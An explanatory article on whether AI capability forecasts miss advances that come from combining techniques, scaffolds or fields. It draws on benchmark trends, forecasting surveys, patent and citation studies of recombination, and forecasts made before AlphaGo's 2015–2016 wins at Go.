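# Do AI capability forecasts miss breakthroughs that come from combining fields?

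## How AI capabilities are forecast, and what it means to miss a combination

A capability forecast is a checkable statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, often with a probability attached. AI policymakers, investors and AI laboratories rely on such forecasts. Most forecasters use domain-by-domain forecasting, which predicts each test or field separately and does not model how the fields affect one another.

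Researchers who study patents and scientific papers have found that some important inventions come from recombination, the joining of existing knowledge, sometimes from distant fields. AI systems could gain abilities in a similar way when developers combine two techniques or give a model new tools, or when training in one field improves a model in another. A forecaster who judges each part separately could be right about all of them and still miss what they can do together.

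### The main methods

Most forecasts are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare models and track them over time. For instance, SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and a model's score is the share it resolves.

The simplest way to forecast a benchmark is to extrapolate its past trend. The curve that forecasters extrapolate most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually one half. In January 2026 the best model on METR's software tasks had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That pace implied somewhat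 under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who works at METR, allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast 24 hours, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In February METR estimated a new model's horizon at roughly 12 hours, though Cotra noted that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By March Cotra thought the 24-hour forecast far too low and guessed at more than 100. In November METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

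Surveys collect the beliefs of the people who build AI systems. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Each respondent considered only four tasks and gave three pairs of year and probability for each. The team fitted a curve to each set of three pairs and averaged the curves. One result was at least an even chance that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028.

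A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, which shows when they change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one with domain experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round from April and May 2026. The best horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. METR measured a horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

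People compete in forecasting tournaments or bet on prediction markets, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a tournament in which 421 people forecast five benchmarks and several real-world outcomes a year ahead. Platforms such as Metaculus also ask questions about the more distant future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that Metaculus users' median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The term roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.

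Written scenarios are the one common forecasting method that routinely describes how advances interact. The best known, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows AI systems that speed up AI research and so bring about their successors sooner. Scenario writers have still been surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated in November that AI was making progress at one leading company 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a speed-up of that size a chance of under 4%. The 1.7 comes from METR's estimate of the company's total acceleration, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so the size of the error is uncertain.

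### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast is not exactly wrong if the event does not happen, so scoring rules are applied over many questions. The most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

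For example, participants in the contest that Epoch AI analysed forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in three areas during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings.

- Cybersecurity: (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16
- Chemical, biological and nuclear: (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49
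- Autonomy: (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% on every question, and nearly two thirds of the penalty comes from the biological question. Three questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

Because the score squares the error, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% to look decisive gives 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse.

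The rule still handles rare jumps poorly. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by a forecaster from the group Samotsvety, points out that "predict no change" does well until a change happens. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one person forecasts 2% every year while another forecasts 0%. In each year without the event, the first gets a penalty of 0.0004 and the second gets none. If the event happens in year 50, their total penalties are 0.98 and 1.00, so the better forecaster trails for 49 years and then finishes slightly ahead. Similarly, someone who expects unusual combinations to produce breakthroughs now and then will look slightly worse on most short track records.

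### Why most forecasts go field by field

Part of the reason is that forecasts have to be scored. A question needs an answer that everyone will accept, and questions about broad abilities rarely have one. The Samotsvety essay mentions at least five competing definitions of "human-level AGI" among forecasters. Benchmarks solve that problem, but each covers only one kind of task. As Sarma and colleagues note, platforms have to set concrete criteria for "reaching AGI" before anyone can bet on it, which narrows the question.

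Forecasters also lack data on new combinations. Extrapolation needs a past trend, and a pairing that nobody has tried has none. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Asking about combinations would also burden survey respondents. The 39 tasks in the survey by Grace and colleagues form 741 pairs, which is too many to ask one researcher about how progress on each task affects the other.

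Even when people are asked to forecast the whole, they do not seem to build it from the parts. Grace and colleagues asked respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled answer gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are almost seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, and some respondents may have had adoption in mind even though the wording excluded it. Whatever the cause, a field that gives such different dates for nearly the same event has no settled way of forecasting a whole from its parts.

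The case for working field by field is that over short periods it has done rather well. These are the benchmark results from the 2025 contest:

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
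| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two of the five medians were almost exact, one was too high, and only Cybench was off by as much as 20 points. Epoch AI observed that scores on these benchmarks tend to move together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying level of ability. If so, forecasting each benchmark separately misses less than it would if the scores were unrelated, because each trend already reflects much of what drives the others. The forecasters did worse on real-world outcomes. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

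### Three kinds of combination

"Combination" covers three different things, and a forecaster can miss any of them.

The standard example of developers combining techniques is computer Go, where programmers joined neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves. The past performance of either technique alone did not show how well the two would work together.

Developers can also improve performance without changing the model by adding a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and repeated attempts. With a scaffold, the model can run as an agent, working through a task in many steps and reacting to results. Cotra mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Elicitation, the effort people spend on getting the best performance out of a given model, can also improve results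 without changing the model. A forecast based on the model's score without these additions can therefore be badly wrong even if the model stays the same.

Transfer is improvement in one field caused by training or progress in another. Developers have made fast gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, because a computer can check the answers. The main open question about METR's latest measurements is how far those gains carry over to work that is hard to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

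These categories overlap. Adding a new training method to a language model counts as a joined technique, but any gains the model then makes in another field count as transfer. In practice, a forecaster would look for the parts of a joined technique in the records of the two methods, the parts of a model with tools in the model's performance without them, and the parts of a transfer in the trends of the two fields.

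### The arithmetic of many steps

Tools and scaffolds matter so much because they let a model attempt long tasks, where success depends heavily on the reliability of each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of finishing is then *p*²⁰. The table gives the result for shorter and longer tasks as well.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
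|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

In the column for 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% barely makes the system useful, because it still fails about seven times in eight. Raising the rate to 99% makes it succeed about four times in five. Someone who tracked only the per-step rate would see a benchmark approaching its ceiling and might well conclude that progress had slowed.

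Whether progress looks sudden depends on what one plots. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of 6 to 7 steps. At 95% the length is 13 to 14 steps, and at 99% it is about 69. For small error rates, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If the error rate halves on a regular schedule, task length grows exponentially at a steady rate, with no jump. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites its earlier finding of roughly this pattern, with time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons has therefore already allowed for the compounding, unlike one who extrapolates scores on short tasks.

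Real tasks depart from the model in at least three ways.

If an agent detects every failed step and retries it once with the same odds of success, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success rate on the 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%. If it detects only half of its failures, its success rate on the task is about 32%. Retrying the whole task also works, provided something can recognise a correct result. At 12% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even after six attempts and 93% after 20. The value of a scaffold therefore depends heavily on how well it can check the work.

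Steps also succeed and fail together. A model that misunderstands the assignment, for example, will get many steps wrong. Suppose a model completes each step 99% of the time on half of all 20-step tasks and 81% of the time on the other half. Its average per step is still 90%, but it finishes 42% of the tasks instead of the 12% expected if every step had an independent 90% chance of success. This correlation raises the success rate early on and makes the later rise less steep.

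The last departure lowers the system's success rate. If 19 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one stays at 10%, the whole system succeeds 8% of the time, and perfecting the other 19 steps would not raise that above 10%. METR may have found such a step in November 2026, when it had models design new AI evaluations for its researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America, METR staff considered none of the designs useful.

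Cotra's discussion of very long projects raises the same obstacle. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each action depends on everything before it. A month of work can be divided fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always should be, so an agent that reliably completes two-week pieces might in principle make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that workers can complete without understanding the whole might itself take two months.

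*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. Steps that benchmarks leave out may also explain part of this gap, as may slight differences between what the companies and METR measure. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that joint effects always exceed expectations.

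### When a miss counts as a combination miss

A combination miss is a forecast that failed because forecasters judged the parts about right but misjudged their joint effect. Nearly every advance combines things, so any surprising advance can easily look like a combination miss in hindsight. Four tests help prevent the label from being applied too loosely.

1. Someone made a dated forecast before the event.
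2. The outcome differed from the forecast.
3. The forecasters had judged the parts about right.
4. The joint effect explains the gap, and a faster general trend does not.

Requiring a dated forecast excludes cases where people were only surprised. Checking that the outcome differed from the forecast takes care, because the measurements are rough. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed human workers on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift any single horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon forecast that is off by less than a factor of two may therefore not be a miss.

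The third test is usually the hardest to apply because people seldom write down their view of the parts. For Cybench, forecasters predicted the benchmark score but not the skills or tools behind it. From the reasons some of them gave, Epoch AI guessed that they had neglected the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant laboratories would be to publish high hacking scores, neither of which is a mistake about a combination.

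The remaining alternative explanation is that AI progress was faster than expected overall. Many forecasters in the 2025 contest expected the companies' revenue to grow two to three times, and it grew about 4.8 times, but this was an underestimate of a single trend. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. In March 2025, Todd argued that four drivers of progress would all keep working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and agent scaffolding. So far all four have, but his forecasts for the end of 2026 were still too low. It looks very much as if he judged each driver well but underestimated their combined effect. However, Todd also found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress over the same 18 months, which is exactly what would happen if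 progress were faster across the board.

Comparing a forecast with others from the same period can help show whether it missed a combination or underestimated the general speed of progress. If predictions for unrelated benchmarks were too low by a similar proportion, general speed is the better explanation. If those predictions were accurate and only the forecast for the combined ability was too low, the combination is the leading explanation. The same comparison works for cases where forecasters expected too much and the component abilities arrived on time but the combined ability did not meet the forecast.

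## What studies of patents and papers show about distant knowledge

Forecasters have few past examples of AI advances that combined fields, but they can look at millions of patents and papers, most of which cite the earlier work they drew on. Economists and sociologists have used these citations to study whether combining distant knowledge leads to unusually important work. The answer depends heavily on how they define importance. Unfamiliar combinations seem to do worse on average, but their results vary more, so they include both failures and big successes. But patents that open new topics tend to draw on a narrow range of earlier work.

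### More pairs than anyone can test

The best-known theory is in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), where the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get better ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) repeats one of his examples, in which Thomas Edison thought of a home lighting network by combining his light bulb with the system that distributed gas.

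A set of *n* ideas forms *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, 100 form 4,950, and 1,000 form 499,500, so ten times as many ideas means about a hundred times as many pairs. If a fixed share of pairs is useful, and each useful pair becomes a new idea, growth eventually explodes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this model, starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs brings the total to 149 ideas. Those form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and testing the new ones adds 61 ideas.

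The table continues that example and compares it with a world in which people can test at most 5,000 new pairs per round.

| Round | Ideas if people test every pair | Ideas if people test at most 5,000 pairs a round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 2 | 210 | 199 |
| 3 | 319 | 249 |
| 4 | 607 | 299 |
| 5 | 1,939 | 349 |
| 6 | 18,889 | 399 |

With the limit, the number of ideas grows by a steady 50 a round, and after six rounds nearly 50,000 pairs remain untested. This illustrates Weitzman's main point, that growth depends less on how many potential ideas people can generate than on how many they can process into something usable. The number of possible combinations is therefore a poor guide to how fast a field will move. The fixed 1% is also an assumption, and the share could well fall over time if people try the most promising pairs first.

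### Two centuries of patents

Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 to find out how much invention consists of combining things. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, covers superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 broad classes.

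Overall, 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but that share has fallen to about 12%. Examiners have added few new codes since about 1870, yet the number of different code combinations has grown about as fast as the number of patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used.

The 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs, and far more combinations of three or more, so inventors have tried only a tiny fraction. They repeat combinations, which would almost never happen if they chose at random. Many combinations are useless; Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso.

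*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, also measured how far apart the combined technologies were. Among patents with several codes, the share with all their codes in one class was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, and was back to about half by 2010. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which helped launch the biotechnology industry, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

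The way the patent office keeps its records may exaggerate the slowdown in new building blocks. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that used the same technology, so a code created in 1950 can appear in the data as if it dated from 1880. The high rate of combination is harder to explain away. Since most ordinary patents also join existing technologies, knowing that an invention did so is almost no help in judging whether it was a breakthrough.

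### Lower averages and wider spreads

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001), Lee Fleming measured a patent's usefulness by the citations it received from later patents. He found that experimenting with new components and new combinations leads to less useful inventions on average, but their usefulness varies more, which can mean both more failures and more breakthroughs.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) reproduces Fleming's measure of familiarity. Each earlier patent that used the same technology adds e^(−t/5) to the score, where *t* is the number of years between the two patents. A patent from five years earlier adds 0.37, and one from ten years earlier adds 0.14. Fleming found that beyond some point, further reuse of components went with more variable results, although he had expected inventions made from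 frequently used components to be more predictable.

Unfamiliar combinations can have a lower average than familiar ones and still produce more big successes. As an invented example, suppose the scores of inventions in each group follow a bell curve. Familiar combinations average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and unfamiliar ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 10. About 4.5% of the unfamiliar combinations score above 25, compared with about 0.1% of the familiar ones. But 38% of the unfamiliar ones score below 5, compared with 16% of the familiar ones. Someone who looked only at the averages would pick the familiar combinations and miss nearly all the high scores.

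*Exploring Uncharted Territory* (Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson, 2020) found that patents with unusual sets of technologies received more citations on average, not fewer. It examined about 1.5 million US patents that inventors applied for between 1990 and 2000, and called a patent an outlier if its set of technologies differed by at least two technologies from that of every existing patent. About 8% of patents qualified. These received 20.8 citations on average, against 17.0 for the rest. However, this simple comparison of averages doesn't account for the two groups coming from somewhat different fields. For instance, one catch-all chemical category made up 13% of outliers but 8% of other patents.

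Both studies also leave out ideas that never became patents. If unusual combinations are more likely to fail before anyone files a patent, both studies make them look better on average than they are.

Kneeland and colleagues also tried to contact the inventors of the 30 most distant patents, and held ten long interviews covering nine of those patents. They concluded that inventors can arrive at unusual inventions by searching for a long time or reasoning from scientific principles, as well as by combining distant knowledge. An invention can therefore be very different from all earlier ones without combining distant knowledge.

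Two later studies, one of more than 500,000 patents and the other of scientific papers, also found that broader or more novel combinations have more variable results. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, argue that this may reflect a general statistical pattern in which groups with higher averages also vary more. This objection is reasonable where broad combinations get more citations on average, but it does not explain Fleming's result, in which the average fell while the variability rose.

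### A few unusual references among many ordinary ones

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same thing in 17.9 million scientific papers. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, the study recorded the two journals that published them. The data covered 15,613 journals, which form about 122 million possible pairs.

Large journals appear together often just because they are large, so a raw count would be misleading. The team used a computer to shuffle the citation links between papers while keeping the number of citations that each paper gave and received. They repeated this many times to see how often each pair of journals would appear by chance. The score for a pair is

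z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / (standard deviation after shuffling)

A positive score means that scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, so the pair is conventional, while a negative score means the pair is atypical. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with many references has many such scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to describe the bulk of the paper and the 10th percentile to describe its more unusual pairs. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited, counting citations over its first eight years. These are the results for papers from the 1990s:

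| Bulk of the references | Unusual pairs at the 10th percentile | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| More conventional than most | Yes | 6.7% | 9.11 |
| More conventional than most | No | 44% | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than most | Yes | about a quarter | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than most | No | about a quarter | 2.05 |

Papers that added some unusual pairs to a very conventional base were nearly twice as likely to become hits as the average paper. "Less conventional" is relative, because science as a whole is very conventional. Fewer than 3% of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero. The most cited papers tended to be around the 85th to 95th percentile of conventionality.

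Multiplying the last two columns shows that the favoured mix accounts for only about one hit in eight, because it is so rare. About half of all hits came from highly conventional papers with no unusual pairs at the 10th percentile. More than 90% of papers with the favoured mix were not hits.

The measure may also miss some work that combines fields. Journals are a rough stand-in for fields, and only 40% of the pairs that crossed disciplines in the 1990s scored as atypical, so a paper can join two disciplines and still look conventional. Reference lists also partly reflect how scientists choose to present their work. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton used calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them with traditional geometry, which his readers accepted. A modern paper that did the same would probably look more conventional than the idea behind it.

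Fontana and colleagues (2020) present the most direct challenge, in a study of 230,000 physics papers. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that atypical journal pairs were a good sign of interdisciplinary work but were not strongly linked to recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize-winning papers. Li and colleagues add the example of Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science but would get a very low atypicality score because its seven references were all standard works of mathematics and logic.

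### New topics from narrow search

If citations mainly show how useful a patent is, they may not show how new its idea is, so Kaplan and Vakili measured the two separately. They collected the 2,826 US patents granted through 2008 on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, which are forms of carbon with many possible uses. Grouping patents with the same owner and an identical abstract left 2,384 inventions.

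Next they ran a topic model on the abstracts. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They set it to find 100 topics, and three nanotechnology researchers labelled them. They counted an invention as opening a topic if the topic made up at least a fifth of its abstract and the invention appeared within 12 months of the topic's start. They found 189 such inventions.

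They measured in two ways how widely each invention drew on earlier work. *Distance* is the average gap between the new patent and each earlier patent it cites. The gap is 0 if both are in the same three-digit class, 0.33 if their classes share only the first two digits, 0.66 if they share only the first digit, and 1 otherwise. *Diversity* is one minus the sum of the squares of each class's share of the citations. If an invention cites five patents in one class, three in another and two in a third, its diversity is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62, before a small correction for short citation lists.

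Inventions that opened new topics drew on less distant and less diverse work than other inventions did. Drawing on distant work was linked to more citations, but the link was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses, and the link for diversity was significant in neither. Inventions that opened new topics also received more citations. Since broad search was linked to fewer new topics, this offset its direct link to more citations, and its total effect on citations was indistinguishable from zero.

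Kaplan and Vakili suggest that people have to know a field deeply to notice what is wrong with it. Inventions that opened a topic were more likely to be among the top 5% by citations (7.2% versus 2.4%, with other factors held equal), but only 20 of the 189 were in that group.

The result comes from a single field, fullerenes and nanotubes, and a topic counts as new only relative to other patents in that field. One topic was reinforced golf balls. The first inventor to put nanotubes into a golf ball combined two rather distant areas, even if the patent cited only nanotube work. The study is therefore better evidence that patents opening new topics cite a narrow range of work than that their inventors combined nothing distant.

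### Extending ideas and displacing them

Li and colleagues asked a related question on a much larger scale, using 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024. They wanted to know whether papers that join distant knowledge replace dominant ideas or build on them. They measured replacement with the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the new paper but none of its references (*Ni*), those that cite both (*Nj*), and those that cite only the references (*Nk*). The index is

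D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 120 cite only the references, D is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A high value means scientists have stopped citing the older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96. The 2001 draft of the human genome, which built on earlier genetics, scores −0.005.

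Papers with more atypical references had lower disruption scores across fields, periods and team sizes. The result also held when Li and colleagues measured atypicality by how far apart the cited fields are in meaning, instead of by journal pairs. Highly disruptive papers usually addressed the same topic as their most-cited reference, whereas atypical papers applied a dominant idea to more distant topics. Li and colleagues' example of an atypical combination is GPS, which combines general relativity with satellite radio navigation.

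Their attempt to get closer to cause and effect is weaker. They compared the preprint and journal versions of 3,382 papers and found that the versions with more atypical references were less disruptive. But authors often add references when they revise, and in one pair the list grew from 18 to 33. A longer list gives later papers more chances to cite something on it, which lowers the index even if nobody uses the new paper differently. If the added references moved 10 papers in the example above from the first group to the second and brought 80 more into the third, D would fall from 0.2 to 0.07.

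Even if the main result is right, its relevance to a forecaster depends on the question. Someone predicting which theories will be overturned should expect little from distant combinations. But for predicting what machines will be able to do, work that extends old ideas matters just as much as work that overturns them, because a technology like GPS creates a new ability either way.

### What citations can and cannot measure

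Most of these studies identify breakthroughs by counting citations, and this causes several problems.

Citations to a patent roughly track its economic value, but Kaplan and Vakili note that they can also reflect the patent's broad legal claims or its inventors' reputation. Citations to papers have similar biases. Both kinds take years to accumulate, so Uzzi and colleagues waited eight years, and Kaplan and Vakili waited five. A forecaster needs to recognise a promising combination before anyone has cited it, and these studies don't show that people can.

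Hits are also defined relative to other papers. If they are always the top 5%, their share stays the same whether science is speeding up or standing still. The method can show which kinds of paper are more likely to be near the top, but not the numbers a forecaster would most want, which are how often breakthroughs occur and how much larger they are than ordinary advances.

The disruption index doesn't simply count citations, but it still depends on who cites whom. Li and colleagues checked it against the judgement of 20 scientists, who nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or developmental. The index would rank a random disruptive paper above a random developmental one 83% of the time. That is a good result, although the scientists had seen definitions that matched the index.

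### What a forecaster can use

The evidence suggests that unfamiliar combinations usually disappoint but occasionally do very well. If so, a forecast for any one of them should keep a modest median but give more probability to a very good result.

Small probabilities can also add up across many attempts. Suppose researchers are trying 20 unusual ways to improve a system, and each has an independent 2% chance of producing a large gain. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. With 50 attempts, it is 64%. A forecaster who reasonably predicts that each attempt will fail will be right about nearly all of them but may still miss a large gain in the system. This is true even if nobody knows which combination will work, although some researchers, including Feng Shi and James Evans, have built models that try to predict it.

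However, trend extrapolation may already include this effect. Youn and colleagues found that new combinations arrived at a steady rate for two centuries. If useful combinations also arrive steadily in AI, the trend in past progress reflects them, and extrapolating it accounts for future ones without identifying them. Raising the forecast to allow for combinations would then count them twice. Combinations should cause large errors mainly when one has an unusually big effect, when people start trying them much faster, or when the forecaster has no trend to extrapolate.

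None of these studies contains a forecast, so none can show whether people underestimate unusual combinations.

### From human inventors to AI systems

So far, people have made most of the choices about how to build AI systems, so the evidence on human inventors should apply to those choices about as well as it does to other engineering. It is less clear how well that evidence applies when AI systems themselves combine knowledge from different fields.

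No person can know every field. Uzzi and colleagues found that 50% of papers by three or more authors had unusual pairs at the 10th percentile, against 36% of papers by one author, and they suggest that teams help because each member can know a different area well. A language model has trained on text from nearly all areas, so it should reach distant ones more easily than a person can. If the difficulty of reaching distant areas is what holds people back, AI systems should make unusual combinations more often. But if new topics come from deep knowledge of one field, as Kaplan and Vakili argue, breadth alone will not produce them.

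Li and colleagues suspect that current AI systems are good at extending ideas but may struggle to replace them unless developers train the systems to do so. They extrapolated this from papers written almost entirely by people and did not test any AI system's work.

Bazzichi and colleagues use an economic model in which firms choose how distant a combination to attempt. Distant combinations are less likely to work but pay more if they do. AI makes success more likely, but it also helps competitors replace a successful product sooner, which reduces the reward for a risky attempt. The model predicts that as firms automate more research tasks, they first attempt more distant combinations and then less distant ones, until the distance falls to zero at full automation.

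That striking last result owes a lot to an assumption. In the model, the power of AI in research is

λ = m^φ × α^κ × (1 − α)^(1−κ)

where *m* is the productivity of AI, α is the share of tasks that AI does, and φ and κ are constants between 0 and 1. The last factor represents the human contribution. Setting κ to 0.5 and ignoring *m*, λ is 0.5 when AI does half the tasks, 0.3 when it does 90%, and 0.1 when it does 99%. At 100% it is zero, however good the AI is. The authors justify this by arguing that AI systems favour fields with plenty of data and that firms using similar systems will pursue the same ideas. Both are plausible, but neither implies that the value of fully automated research must be exactly zero. The model is useful for showing how competition could discourage ambitious combinations, and much less useful as a forecast of what automated research will achieve.

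Weitzman's limit probably carries over best, because it does not depend on who has the ideas. In the earlier table, doubling the number of pairs people can test each round from 5,000 to 10,000 raises the total after six rounds from 399 ideas to 610. AI systems can raise that limit a great deal where a computer can check the result, as in board games, formal mathematics and much of programming. In laboratory biology, a person or a robot still has to run the experiment, and cells take time to grow. Combinations will therefore probably surprise forecasters sooner in fields where a computer can check the results.

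## Go, 2014 to 2016: joining tree search with neural networks

Go is one field where a computer can check the results, because the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in 2014 the best Go programs played only as well as strong amateurs. In October 2015 a program called AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, developed the program. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

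### Forecasts before AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, says people had thought a program's win over a professional at full-sized Go was at least a decade away. Its evidence for this is thin. It cites three works, two of which date from 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of at least ten years was correct. The third is a 2014 *Wired* article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, expected it to take about another ten years.

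Brundage (2016) showed that other experts disagreed with Coulom in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published shortly before the match against Lee. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question but had found several individual forecasts.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Trend line passes the best humans in 4 years | About a year too early |
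| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | About ten more years | About eight years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who developed a program that essentially solved a form of poker | Five years at most | Correct |

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who had worked on the Go program Fuego, wrote that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. They gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast.

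Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones, give another rough trend line. In August 2008 the program MoGo, running on an 800-core supercomputer, beat the professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. According to a spectator's report in Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008), the audience was shocked. By July 2014 another program, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional with only a four-stone handicap.

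To compare such games, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts one handicap stone as one amateur grade and one professional grade as a third of an amateur grade. Kim was an 8-dan professional. If Crazy Stone's opponent was 9 dan, the top rank, programs gained about 5.3 amateur grades in six years, or 0.9 a year. At that rate, a program would have matched a 2-dan professional such as Fan Hui in late 2015 and a 9-dan professional such as Lee in the first half of 2018. On this estimate, AlphaGo beat Fan roughly on schedule and Lee about two years early.

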